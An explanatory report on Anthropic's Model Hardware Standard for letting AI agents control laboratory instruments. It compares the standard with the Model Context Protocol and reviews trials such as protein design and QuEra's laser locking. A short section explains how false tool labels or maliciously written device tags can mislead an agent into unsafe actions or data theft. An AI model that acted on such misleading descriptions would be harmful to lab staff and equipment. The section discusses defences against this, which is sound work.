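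The experiment is too small to estimate uplift reliably, meaning how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Each team's members worked together, so there was only one result with Claude and one without, and one especially capable programmer could explain the difference. The hint probably narrowed the gap. But all the participants normally used Claude every day, and Anthropic acknowledges that the difference would probably have been smaller among people less used to AI. The team with Claude also happened to get the only standalone controller, which made it faster in the first phase for reasons unrelated to AI. The observation about where people got stuck is more useful than the factor of two.

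### Claude Science and the protein binders

In February 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and with HHMI, which runs Janelia. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock in April for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that built AI tools for drug development. Anthropic also planned its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases.

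On 30 June Anthropic launched Claude Science, software that gives scientists access to Claude and more than 60 scientific databases and connectors in one place. A coordinating agent divides a task among specialist agents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. The software can run on a laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive datasets stay there.

Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to healthcare and life science customers, said at the launch that Claude could now "run the work". That claim was too broad for the product in June, since none of the features Buntz describes operates a laboratory instrument. Jandali also acknowledged that the scientific process stalls between the experiment at the bench and the analysis at the computer. Claude Science speeds up the analysis.

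Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published nine days before the MHS preview, describes a study in which Claude designed protein binders. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Anthropic gave two Claude models a long set of instructions, internet access and powerful computers, and asked for 30 designs per target. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, Claude chose where on the target the binder should attach, ran existing specialist models to generate candidates, and selected the most promising. People approved access requests and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific guidance after the start.

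Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them in a wet lab. They found 354 binders among 1,320 designs, with at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22% and 35% depending on the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. That comparison is rough because the typical range comes from a public collection of campaigns against other sets of targets. RBX1, a target from one of Adaptyv's design competitions, allows a closer comparison. In one set-up, 40% of Claude's designs for RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' entries, and Claude's top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

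Claude failed on some difficult proteins. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a large and smooth bacterial protein, had a confirmed effect. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and the measurements were inconclusive.

Laboratory work made the results credible, but Claude had no part in it. Anthropic ordered the designed proteins from the two companies, and such testing still takes weeks. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 had used the results of each round to design the next, whereas Claude's design sessions ended before the tests. An interface to the instruments could help Claude use test results in the same way, though the proteins would still take time to make.

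A smaller test in the same article came closer to the instruments. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a chemical. One file was in an undocumented format that only the manufacturer's software was meant to read. Claude worked out the format and confirmed its reading by reproducing the totals that the instrument had stored for all 2,664 scans. It estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. Although the test covered only one sample and Claude had no control over the instrument, it shows that a capable model can get past some proprietary barriers without a manufacturer's help.

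### Physical AI

Physical AI usually means AI that senses or acts on the physical world through machines. The term covers two different kinds of work described by Xu and colleagues: robot learning, in which robots learn general physical skills, and AI for science, in which AI chooses experiments and observations. Much recent robot learning uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a model might learn to pick up a tube left at an odd angle.

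MHS alone belongs to neither group because it contains no AI model. An agent that uses it sends commands, and the machine controls its own motors. Xu and colleagues consider even a scripted liquid handler embodied, because it acts on a physical sample, but not adaptive if a person selects the experiments. An agent connected through MHS could make such a system adaptive.

Forlini's phrase "first move into physical AI" is accurate if it refers to Anthropic's products, but not if it refers to its research, because Project Fetch took place nine months earlier. The company had an even earlier link to the physical world in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office while people did the physical work.

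Cool told Forlini that the purpose of an interface was to avoid vendor lock-in. Anthropic's position suggests other motives. Its models are good at writing code and reading documentation, and Project Fetch indicated that these skills help most with connecting to hardware. Laboratories already own machines that can move liquids and focus microscopes precisely, so Anthropic does not have to build them.

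Building robot-control models would be a different undertaking, because developers train them on data from many robots and the models have to produce movements quickly enough to control a machine in motion. An interface needs much less data and speed, and every instrument it connects gives customers another use for Claude. However, competitors' models can use the same interface, so Anthropic would have to win that business on the quality of its model. The approach also depends on other companies' hardware. For example, an agent can't load a centrifuge through MHS if the laboratory has no machine to do the loading.

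By mid-2026, OpenAI had run experiments on a larger scale than Anthropic, but only through one partner's laboratory and with a file format made for one type of experiment. OpenAI had also built a specialist biology model, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes a version available only to trusted organisations.

Google DeepMind's database of predicted materials helped to select A-Lab's targets, and in March 2025 the company introduced Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model for controlling robots. The chipmaker Nvidia released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, in the same month. Scientific American reported that Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly had also announced a five-year AI laboratory for drug discovery worth up to $1 billion.

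A laboratory could combine these approaches, using a robot-control model to handle awkward objects and MHS to let an agent request the movement. The companies had not yet settled on such a combination when the preview opened. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that Nvidia planned to buy for $13 billion, was one of Anthropic's MHS partners, but the robotic duck it launched on the day of the preview did not use the standard.

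## How the Model Hardware Standard describes and controls an instrument

MHS grew out of a problem at Janelia, where the parts of a microscope often came with separate software. According to noze, the standard started when Arco Bast, who works in Janelia's Spruston lab, had the idea of keeping the current state of every part in one place that any program could read. The version in the research preview adds descriptions written for a language model and limits that the agent must obey.

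### One shared record of the microscope

Virginie Ruetten, a scientist in Janelia's Ahrens lab, studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. She uses a two-photon microscope, which scans a laser across living tissue and collects the light it gives off. The microscope needed seven programs from different vendors, which she had to start in a fixed order. The detectors ran in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and the cameras ran in other software. Using the vendors' programs side by side is the easiest way to get a microscope working because nobody has to write code, but it is awkward when one part has to respond to another. For example, the camera's program may have no way to detect that the stage has moved.

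Ruetten used MHS to replace this arrangement with a single state dictionary in shared memory. In programming, a dictionary is a list of names with a value attached to each. A small one for a microscope might look like this, with invented names and values:

| Name | Value |
|---|---|
| Stage position, x | 12.40 mm |
| Stage position, y | 8.15 mm |
| Focus depth | 0.21 mm |
| Laser power | 15 mW |
| Camera exposure | 20 ms |
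| Latest camera frame | 4,182 |

An operating system normally keeps each program's memory private, but shared memory is a region that several programs on the same computer can open. The stage's program writes each new position there, and the camera's program can read it when taking a picture and save the position with the image. Neither program needs information about who made the other device. Programs can control devices the same way. If the dictionary has an entry for the stage's target position, any program can change it. The stage's program then detects the change, drives the motor and updates the actual position as the stage moves.

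Adding a device takes about the same amount of work however many are already connected, because the new device's program only has to work with the dictionary and the other programs stay as they are. According to noze's summary of Ruetten's account, adding a camera used to take days and now takes minutes. That covers only the connection, though. If the laser should switch on when the new camera films an animal moving, someone still has to write that rule, and the dictionary doesn't make it any simpler.

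Shared memory is also fast because no message has to cross a network. A program can usually read a value from it in less than a microsecond. Bast probably meant this when he told Buntz that devices "communicate at bare-metal speed", though he gave no figure. He used MHS to move a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and capture side views in real time. The motors in an experiment like this are much slower than the memory, so the software is unlikely to cause the delay.

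Programs on different computers can't share memory in this way, and many laboratories spread their instruments over several computers. One early trial, at Carnegie Mellon University, used three. To support such setups, MHS has to work over networks too, and Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* states that it does. The announcement doesn't mention the shared dictionary, so it is unclear whether every MHS driver keeps one or only those on the Janelia rigs do.

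### The driver

Each device connects to MHS through a standardised driver. The driver offers a set of basic commands, called primitives, such as "read" and "write". For example, getting a temperature is a read, and setting one is a write. The driver translates each primitive into a form the device's own interface accepts.

Reads and writes can carry out actions as well as take measurements and change settings. Starting a centrifuge can be a write that changes its speed from zero to 3,000 revolutions per minute. Taking a picture can be a write that switches on an entry called "capture", followed by a read of the image. Programmers have long controlled electronic chips in a similar way, by reading and writing numbered memory locations. An agent has very few commands to learn, but the commands themselves carry little meaning. Writing 50 to "speed" might turn a stirrer gently or swing a robotic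 arm across a bench, and the agent can tell which only from the description of the device. SiLA 2, by contrast, lets the author of a feature define a separate command for each action.

A driver can also hide an awkward interface. At Carnegie Mellon, the robotic arm was controlled by a scheduling program that watched a folder for job files. The liquid handler accepted commands only through an old Windows scripting system, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only a program with on-screen buttons. According to noze, the researchers wrote MHS drivers for these instruments. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. Presumably the plate reader's driver operated the on-screen program, much as the nanomaterials laboratory did with simulated mouse clicks, which would make it just as fragile.

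MBF Bioscience is testing an MHS driver for ScanImage, its program that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. ScanImage already controls scanners, focusing devices and stages from many makers, so the driver presents the whole microscope as a single device. A "device" in MHS can therefore be anything from one heater to a complete instrument with its own control software.

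An agent or any other program can use this driver to set the shape and timing of a scan, the signals that trigger it, the channels to record and how to save the data. It can read the images as they arrive, each labelled with its region, channel and time. It can change only a few settings during a scan. It can monitor the microscope's progress and health, which helps to tell a slow run from a failing one. An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware without waiting behind other commands.

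Before the microscope gets ready to scan, the driver checks the whole configuration together, because settings that are valid individually can be impossible in combination. Suppose a scanning mirror can sweep 16,000 lines a second. It can record 500 lines 30 times a second or 1,000 lines 15 times a second, but not 1,000 lines 30 times a second, which would take 30,000 sweeps a second. A driver that only compared each setting with a minimum and a maximum would accept that last combination. MBF Bioscience had not released the driver to customers when it described these checks, and it is unclear whether MHS requires them of every driver or the company added them itself.

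### Discovery

An MHS driver makes its device discoverable to agents and other devices on the network in a standard format, so a person doesn't have to give the agent a list of addresses and model numbers.

Tetsuwan Scientific, which took part in the early trials, uses the standard in its laboratory software, ResearchOS. The software accepts instructions that don't name a centrifuge, such as "spin at 15,000 rpm for five minutes". It then queries the network for a suitable machine and converts the instruction into that machine's settings, so two laboratories with different centrifuges could run the same protocol.

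Finding a substitute machine is easier than knowing that it will give the same result. The force on a sample in a centrifuge depends on the rotor's radius as well as its speed. As a multiple of gravity, the force is about 0.0000112 × r × N², where r is the radius in centimetres and N is the speed in revolutions per minute. At 15,000 revolutions per minute, an 8-centimetre rotor produces about 20,100 times gravity and a 10-centimetre rotor about 25,200. Software that matched only the speed when switching from the smaller rotor to the larger one would apply 25% more force. To match the force, it also needs the radius, which the machine's command set may well not include.

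### Tags and the reference file

An MHS driver contains tags, which are notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't show. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which an agent needs to know to move the arm safely.

Users can write the tags themselves or talk to an agent that interviews them about their equipment. The interview is sensible because people who know a machine well often don't notice what they know. Someone who always lets a lamp warm up for ten minutes might not think to write this down but would mention it if asked how to start the machine. The agent still has to ask the right question, and Anthropic has published no examples of the interviews or figures on what they miss.

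The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* explains that the vendor of a heavy robotic arm can specify the speeds and angles an AI may use. A laboratory might want stricter limits, for instance because the arm stands next to an expensive microscope. Anthropic hasn't said whether MHS applies the stricter of the two limits, which would be the obvious rule.

The driver generates a reference file from the tags. The file covers what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. The agent reads it before using the device. Because the driver generates the file, a user who corrects a tag shouldn't have to edit a separate manual.

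How a tag becomes an enforced limit is the least clear part of the design. A language model can interpret "move slowly near the microscope", but a driver needs a number to compare with the requested speed, such as 50 millimetres a second. MBF Bioscience writes that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops in the standard. *Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum computing company that tested MHS, adds that the enforcement happens at the hardware interface and is independent of the model. The limits must therefore exist in a form that ordinary code can check. Either people enter them separately from the prose, or something converts the prose into numbers. If a language model does the conversion, it could turn "never above 45" into a limit of 54, and the driver would then enforce the wrong value. Whichever method MHS uses, a person should review the resulting limits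 before an agent uses the machine.

Anthropic's own trials suggest that it overstates what the reference file can do when it claims that the file "gives the agent everything it needs to know to operate the device". At Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for software bugs until the researchers explained them. A description of the liquid handler would not normally cover how the liquid itself behaves. A tag could warn about foam once someone had run into the problem, but nobody can list every problem a sample might cause.

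### Three ways to send commands

Once the agent has read the file, it can control the device through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the command line or code files.

MCP is Anthropic's open protocol for connecting AI applications to software tools and data. It makes an instrument's functions available to the model as tools. The model picks a tool, fills in the values and gets the result before choosing again. This process suits decisions that depend on the latest result, such as whether an image needs another focus adjustment. MCP also suits applications that can call tools but can't run programs on the laboratory's computer.

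At the command line, the agent types commands into a terminal, as a person would. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code already work this way, and many developers use Claude Code with individual pieces of equipment. A scientist can repeat what the agent did by typing the same command, which makes the command line convenient for setting up and testing a new device.

Code files are programs that call the driver's functions directly. They can contain loops and conditions and combine commands for several devices. Anthropic recommends them for long tasks and for operations that have to run faster than the model can reason. An agent can switch between routes within a single job. For example, it might use MCP to try out a camera, then write a code file for the repetitive part and start it from the command line.

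Even code files are too slow for some purposes. At QuEra, dedicated electronics correct the laser's frequency within microseconds, and the program Claude wrote only supervises them. Likewise, the ScanImage driver lets an agent choose the trigger signals for a scan, but these are electrical signals that reach the detector much faster and with more consistent timing than commands from a script could.

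### How an agent replaces its own reasoning with a script

In Anthropic's laser test, Claude moved from single adjustments to a script once it understood how the laser responded. Anthropic hasn't published the script, but a simple version of the problem shows what there is to learn. Suppose two motors tilt a mirror, and the camera shows the beam as a spot. The agent moves motor A by ten steps, and the spot moves 4 pixels right and 1 pixel up. It moves motor B by ten steps, and the spot moves 1 pixel left and 4 pixels up. If the response is proportional, a steps of motor A and b steps of motor B together move the spot by:

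- 0.4a − 0.1b pixels to the right
- 0.1a + 0.4b pixels up

If the spot has to move 14 pixels right and 12 pixels up, solving the two equations gives a = 40 and b = 20. The agent had to explore to find the four coefficients because they depend on the positions of the mirror, motors and camera in this laboratory. Once it has them, it doesn't need to reason any further. The script takes a picture, measures the error, solves the equations, moves the motors and takes another picture to check. Real motors have some slack, so the spot will probably miss slightly on the first attempt, and the script should repeat the cycle until the error is small enough.

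The script works only while the coefficients stay roughly right. If someone bumps the camera so that it sits upside down, every correction will push the spot further from the target. A well-written script would stop when the error grew, and the agent could then explore again.

noze sees the same pattern in all the published trials, where it finds that the agent produces a fixed program and then leaves. This describes the laser alignment and QuEra's main result well, but it's too neat as a general rule. At the University of Washington, an agent supervised a DNA-copying reaction while it ran and stopped it at the right moment. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent threw out an unsatisfactory plate and repeated the experiment over a different range of concentrations. In both cases the agent was useful because it was still there to judge the results. A script makes most sense when the task recurs often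 and a program can measure whether it has succeeded.

### An invented example: the heated stage

The following example shows how the parts might fit together. The device, file and commands are invented, because the specification was not public when the preview opened.

A laboratory buys a microscope stage that can heat a sample. A technician connects it and answers the interviewing agent's questions. The technician explains that the temperature sensor sits in the metal plate, so the sample reaches a new temperature about two minutes after the plate does. The glue in the sample holders softens above 45 degrees, so the technician sets a maximum of 42. The driver generates this reference file:

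| Heading | Content |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Plate temperature in °C; stage position in mm |
| Adjustable settings | Target temperature; stage position |
| Enforced limits | Temperature from 20 to 42 °C; position from 0 to 100 mm on each axis |
| Notes | The sample lags about two minutes behind the plate. Glue in the holders softens above 45 °C. |

A scientist asks an agent that has never used this stage to warm some cells to 37 degrees and photograph them. The agent finds the stage on the network and reads the file. It reads the plate temperature, which is 24 degrees, and writes a target of 37. It keeps checking the temperature until the plate reaches 37. Because of the note, it then waits another two minutes for the cells to finish warming before it photographs them.

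The scientist then wants to know how the cells look at 45 degrees. The agent writes 45 as the new target. The driver compares this with the maximum of 42, rejects the command and returns an error that gives the limit. The stage stays at 37. A capable agent would probably have noticed the limit in the file and not tried, but the driver's check works even when the agent is careless. The agent reports the problem and suggests a series from 30 to 42 degrees.

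The series has 13 temperatures, and the scientist wants pictures at 20 positions for each, 260 in total. The agent writes a code file that chains the stage to a camera:

```
for each temperature from 30 to 42:
    write the stage's target temperature
    wait until the plate is within 0.1 degrees of it
    wait two minutes
    for each of the 20 positions:
        write the stage's position
        wait until the stage has stopped
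        write "capture" to the camera
        read the image
        save it with the temperature and position
```

Each picture takes two writes, one to move the stage and one to trigger the camera, so 260 pictures take 520 writes. If the agent thought for five seconds before each write, that would add about 43 minutes. A script that needs half a second per picture takes all 260 in just over two minutes. Heating and waiting add the same time either way. The script also takes the pictures at regular intervals, which makes it easier to compare cells that change over time.

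An older standard such as SiLA 2 could also have supported much of this example. MHS mainly adds a standard place to record the technician's remark about the two-minute lag, and an agent that can act on it.

### Undocumented parts of the design

On 29 August, two days after the preview opened, noze looked for documentation and found no public text of the standard, no licence, no written security model and no conformance suite (a set of tests that shows whether a driver follows the standard). Anthropic's GitHub account had no repository for MHS. Other developers had already posted projects in response to the announcement, and one was described as waiting for the real specification, so GitHub code named MHS doesn't necessarily reflect Anthropic's design. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon plan to publish their drivers, which should at least show how a few working ones are built.

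Anthropic hasn't specified the format of the reference file, and says only that discovery uses a standard format. A language model could read free text, but an ordinary program couldn't reliably extract a limit from it. Both could use fixed fields, though somebody would have to decide which fields to include. Anthropic also hasn't explained what stops an unauthorised program on the same network from discovering a device and sending it commands.

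No public account of the standard gives a limit on how long a driver may take to respond. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a heated stage but could ruin an experiment that has to switch on a light when a neuron fires. A laboratory would need to know the longest delay as well as the average, especially when the devices are connected to different computers.

Anthropic also hasn't said how, or whether, MHS prevents clients from interfering with each other. MBF Bioscience expects different programs to use ScanImage through the same interface. In the heated-stage example, a colleague's program might write a target of 25 degrees halfway through the series. In a plain shared dictionary, the most recent write replaces earlier ones, so the plate would cool and the agent's script would wait indefinitely for the temperature it had requested. With shared memory, a program can also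 read a position while another is updating it and get the new x with the old y. Locks, which give one program sole use of a device or value for a short time, are a standard remedy for both problems. SiLA 2 has an optional lock, and the proposed Lab Agent Protocol has leases.

Units raise a similar question. An agent that reads "degrees Celsius" in a description will probably send the right number, but a fixed script can't adapt when it runs on another maker's stage that uses different units. A standard can prevent this by requiring every value to carry its unit. Tetsuwan's own software converted the settings for each centrifuge, which leaves open how much of that conversion MHS can do. Calibration is harder to describe because it changes. The tag "the sensor reads 0.4 degrees too high" may be true in August and false after a technician services the stage in October. LADS has a place for an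 instrument's calibration status, but it is unclear whether MHS has an equivalent or relies on tags.

A wrong tag may be the hardest problem to detect. If the technician had typed a maximum of 24 degrees instead of 42, the agent's first request for 37 would have failed and someone would have investigated. But suppose the sample lags ten minutes behind the plate and the technician entered two. Every command succeeds, every value stays within its limits, and the script saves 260 sharp pictures labelled with temperatures that the cells had not reached. The driver cannot detect the error because it measures only the plate. The laboratory could catch it by putting a second thermometer in a test sample, and an agent could suggest this during the interview. None of the published accounts describes a routine check of tags against the machine.

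## How the Model Hardware Standard relates to the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and its staff present MCP as the precedent for the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). The Next Web quoted Alek Kemeny as saying, "What MCP did for software, MHS will do for the hardware world." MCP carries requests between an AI application and a program, whereas MHS connects programs to machines and machines to one another.

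### How MCP works

The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude's desktop app. A server is a program that gives the model a capability, such as searching a calendar or heating a beaker. The host creates a separate client to communicate with each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are actions the model can request. Resources are data the host can fetch, such as a log of past runs, and prompts are reusable message templates.

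Tools matter most for instruments. Suppose a laboratory writes an MCP server for a stirrer that can also heat. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the reply might include this invented entry, simplified here:

```
name:         set_temperature
description:  Sets the hotplate's target temperature. The liquid
              warms several minutes later than the plate.
input:        celsius, a number from 20 to 300
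```

The host gives this text to the model together with the scientist's request, and it may be the model's only information about the stirrer. To heat water to 60 degrees, the model produces a call to "set_temperature" with the value 60. The client passes the call to the server, which translates it into the stirrer's own command and returns the result. If the call specifies 350 degrees, the server returns an error with the permitted range. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends passing such errors to the model, which can often correct the value. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A server can also reply with a question for the user, such as whether the beaker is in place, and carry out the call once the client repeats it with the answer.

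The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP project plans the next for March 2027. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July version removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to link one call to the next. A server that needs to link calls issues a short code called a handle, which the model repeats in later calls. A stirrer's server could issue a booking code this way and refuse calls from anyone without it. The change mainly helps web services that run on many computers, since any of those computers can now answer any request, and it makes little difference to a single stirrer.

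### Does MHS need MCP?

Anthropic describes MCP as one way to control a device through MHS, alongside the command line and code files. Buntz also states that MHS is not limited to MCP. A laboratory whose agent writes code files could therefore use MHS without an MCP server. Forlini described a closer relationship in Fortune, writing that MHS is "built on" MCP.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is adding MHS to Strands Robots, its library for connecting agents to robots. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that robots using the library can already exchange data and commands through Zenoh, a protocol for direct connections on a local network, or AWS IoT Core, a cloud service. MHS will be another option, which a developer selects by changing one setting. AWS is thus using MHS to connect devices to each other, which MCP does not do. In the published code, the agent controls the robot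 from within a Python program, without an MCP server.

Forlini's wording is fair if it means that Anthropic applied the idea behind MCP to hardware, but misleading if it means that MHS runs on top of MCP. Where a laboratory uses both, the MCP server receives the model's request and passes it to the MHS driver, which operates the machine. Anthropic may have reused parts of MCP inside MHS, such as its format for descriptions, but nobody outside the preview can check this until the specification is public.

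### One instrument, then two

A laboratory that wants an agent to run one stirrer may not need MHS. An MCP server can describe the stirrer, include the note about the slow-warming liquid and reject temperatures outside the stirrer's range. Any AI application that supports MCP can use the server. Setup can be quick. In March 2026, the developer pavankumart18 (2026) used an MCP server to link Claude Code to robot simulators in a single session. Three of the four simulators worked, and the experiment got as far as coordinating two simulated arms.

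Adding a second instrument is harder because MCP deliberately isolates servers from one another. Suppose a camera should photograph the beaker when the plate reaches 60 degrees, and each instrument has its own server. The model has to read the temperature from one server, decide what to do, and then call the other. If each decision takes five seconds and the plate warms by 0.2 degrees a second, a reading just below 60 is followed by one at about 61. The model takes another five seconds to request the picture, when the plate is at about 62.

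The laboratory could avoid the delay without MHS. The host could run a script that calls both servers, or a developer could write one server that controls both instruments. Either way, someone would have to build and maintain an integration for that pair of instruments. With MHS, the camera's program can get the temperature directly, through the same interface it would use for any other device.

Images are also awkward to send through MCP. A tool returns an image as text, in an encoding that makes it a third larger. A camera with 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and two bytes per pixel produces 8.4 megabytes per picture, or 11.2 megabytes once encoded. Thirty pictures a second would produce about 336 megabytes of text, far more than a model could read. In November 2026 the MCP project published a draft extension that sends large files straight to their destination, so that the model handles only a description.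 This would suit a finished recording better than a live feed. MBF Bioscience's MHS driver for microscopes, by contrast, lets programs read images as they arrive.

Neither MHS nor MCP defines common behaviour for similar devices. Kemeny told Forlini that MCP is "kind of like the USB" for connecting AI to software, but USB also defines common behaviour for classes of device such as keyboards, so a program can use a keyboard released years after the program. Two MCP servers for stirrers can have entirely different tools. MHS reduces the commands to a few, such as read and write, but Anthropic hasn't published common names for the settings those commands act on.

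### Point by point

| | MCP | MHS |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A program's functions and data | A device's measurements, settings, physical traits and limits |
| Who writes the description | The server's developer | The device's maker or user, sometimes with an agent's help |
| Limits | Servers must check inputs, but labels about risk are only hints | The driver enforces the limits |
| Speed | Usually one model decision per call | Scripts can run many commands without the model |
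| Undoing an action | Optional labels for destructive and repeatable actions | No published equivalent |
| Links between devices | Through the host | Direct |

The MCP specification requires servers to validate every input, so a well-written MCP server for the stirrer would reject a request for 350 degrees, just as an MHS driver would. But the server checks only the calls that pass through it, so a script that sends commands straight to the stirrer avoids the check. In MHS, all three routes go through the driver, so the same limit applies to tool calls and scripts. A program could still bypass the limit by using the manufacturer's own interface, unless the laboratory blocks access to it.

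Language models' slowness may become less of a problem as they improve. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) describes a common view among researchers that language models respond too slowly to control a robot fully and understand space and physical causes poorly, but thinks these limitations are "starting to melt away". A faster model could itself time the photograph of the beaker, though it still wouldn't replace electronics that react within microseconds.

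MCP provides more information about whether an action can be undone. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, and an application should assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive and unsafe to repeat. The "safe to repeat" label helps when a reply gets lost and the application doesn't know whether the command went through. The application can safely resend a command to set the stirrer to 60 degrees, but resending one to dispense 50 microlitres could leave 100 in the well.

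MCP's label for destructive actions suits software better than chemistry, because it contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Adding a record to a database and adding acid to a sample are both additive, but a user can usually delete the record, while nobody can take the acid back out. MCP developers have discussed a separate label for actions that users can reverse, which would be more useful in a laboratory. An MHS tag could include a warning to the agent that a step is irreversible, but only in prose.

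### When a description misleads the model

A model can be wrong about a tool if it relies on a false description. In a post on tool labels, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) give the example of a server that labels a tool read-only when the tool deletes files. MCP therefore requires applications to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers advise developers to use the labels for convenience, such as deciding when to ask for confirmation, and to rely on fixed controls for safety.

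MHS tags carry the same risk. Suppose a laboratory downloads a driver for a robotic arm, and a tag wrongly states that the arm stops when it touches a person. An agent might then move the arm faster than it should. A speed limit in the driver would help if someone who knew the arm had set it. But if the tag's careless or malicious author also set the limit, it might be wrong too. The laboratory would have to check both against the manufacturer's manual, and keep people out of the arm's reach until it had.

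The maintainers also point out that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. They are concerned about data theft, which becomes possible when one tool reads private files and another sends messages. Laboratory equipment can also be dangerous in combination. A pump and a hotplate can each stay within their limits while the pump adds a flammable solvent to a beaker that the hotplate has already made too hot. MHS lets devices share their state, so the pump's driver could in principle check the hotplate's temperature first. Anthropic hasn't said whether a driver's limits can depend on another device.

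### How MCP spread, and whether MHS can follow

Kemeny's comparison assumes that MHS will spread as MCP did. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source needed its own custom connection before MCP, which is very close to the complaint about instruments. Anthropic released MCP as open source with some servers ready to install. The Hugging Face community article *MCP is at a Tipping Point* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it by June 2025.

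In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, the code libraries for building clients and servers. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same library again when they rebuild a program. The growth is still large, and the support from rival AI companies is easy to verify.

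Anthropic gave up control of MCP on 9 December 2025 by donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists all three as founding members at the $350,000 level, along with AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted MCP at least six months earlier, so neutral ownership can't be why they did, though it may help keep them using it. Anthropic's control of MHS therefore needn't deter its competitors from adopting it.

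MHS can also benefit directly from MCP's success. When MCP came out, AI companies had to add support for it to their applications, and many of those applications can now reach an MHS device through MCP with little or no new code. Most of the remaining work is on the machines, where the conditions that helped MCP succeed are weaker.

GitHub says a core reason MCP grew is that it was open from the start, so other companies could help build it. Anthropic opened MHS only to selected applicants so that it could develop safety tests before a wider release. This is a sensible precaution with machines that can injure people, but for now most developers can't write drivers for MHS.

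Drivers also take more effort to test than MCP servers, which the protocol's designers wanted to be "extremely easy to build". A developer can usually test a server for a web service on a laptop at almost no cost. Testing a centrifuge driver requires a centrifuge, which a mistake could damage. Simulation solves part of this problem. For example, Strands Robots runs a simulated arm by default, and the same agent code can then control the real one. But a simulator is less likely to reproduce the foam that confused Claude at Genentech.

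The writer Anil Dash (2025) called the MCP specification "kinda mid" but thinks its loose rules helped it, because slightly under-specified protocols win on the web when everyone adopts them quickly. Loose rules work for software partly because a model that calls a tool incorrectly can often read the error and try again. But a liquid handler that misreads a volume may use up the only sample. MHS therefore needs exact rules for units, timing and limits, which instrument makers will probably be slow to adopt, as they were with SiLA 2.

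Software companies also had an immediate reason to support MCP, because it increased use of services they already sold. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly 20% of interactive queries each month. Instrument makers earn much of their money from selling machines, and some may prefer to keep customers on their own control software. They have more to gain from MHS if buyers ask for it, and buyers will want evidence that it works on real equipment.

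## The laser trial at QuEra

The most detailed evidence on how MHS performs comes from QuEra, a Boston company that builds neutral-atom quantum computers. In spring 2026, QuEra let Claude experiment on a laser until Claude had written a program that returns the laser to its working frequency after a disturbance. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 timed trials. Claude then adjusted the laser's control settings so that it held its frequency more steadily. QuEra ran the tests and reported the figures itself, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its machines can run without specialists.

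### Why the laser needs an exact frequency

A neutral-atom computer stores information in individual atoms, which lasers cool and move, according to QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules*. Laser pulses also carry out the calculation, by switching atoms between two states that stand for 0 and 1. A pulse does this reliably only if the light's frequency matches the energy gap between the states. For a steady laser, the highest chance that a pulse flips an atom is:

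Ω² / (Ω² + Δ²)

Here Ω is how strongly the light drives the atom and Δ is the error in the laser's frequency, both in kilohertz. If Ω is 10, an error of 1 kilohertz lowers the chance from 100% to 99%, and an error of 10 kilohertz lowers it to 50%. A calculation can need thousands of pulses, so even a 1% failure rate is a serious problem.

QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* gives a frequency tolerance of 1 kilohertz in either direction as an example. The trial used a titanium-sapphire laser, which emits infrared light. At a wavelength of 800 nanometres, the light's frequency is about 375 trillion hertz, so the tolerance is about three parts in a trillion.

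Vibration and changes in temperature and air pressure keep shifting the laser away from its target frequency, and a feedback loop called a lock corrects it. Yan, Lannig and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering*. The loop compares the laser with a reference cavity, a pair of mirrors a fixed distance apart that lets in light only at certain frequencies. A mismatch produces an error signal, which fast electronics use to correct the laser. At QuEra, a slow control with a wide range corrects large drifts, and faster controls with smaller ranges remove the remaining jitter.

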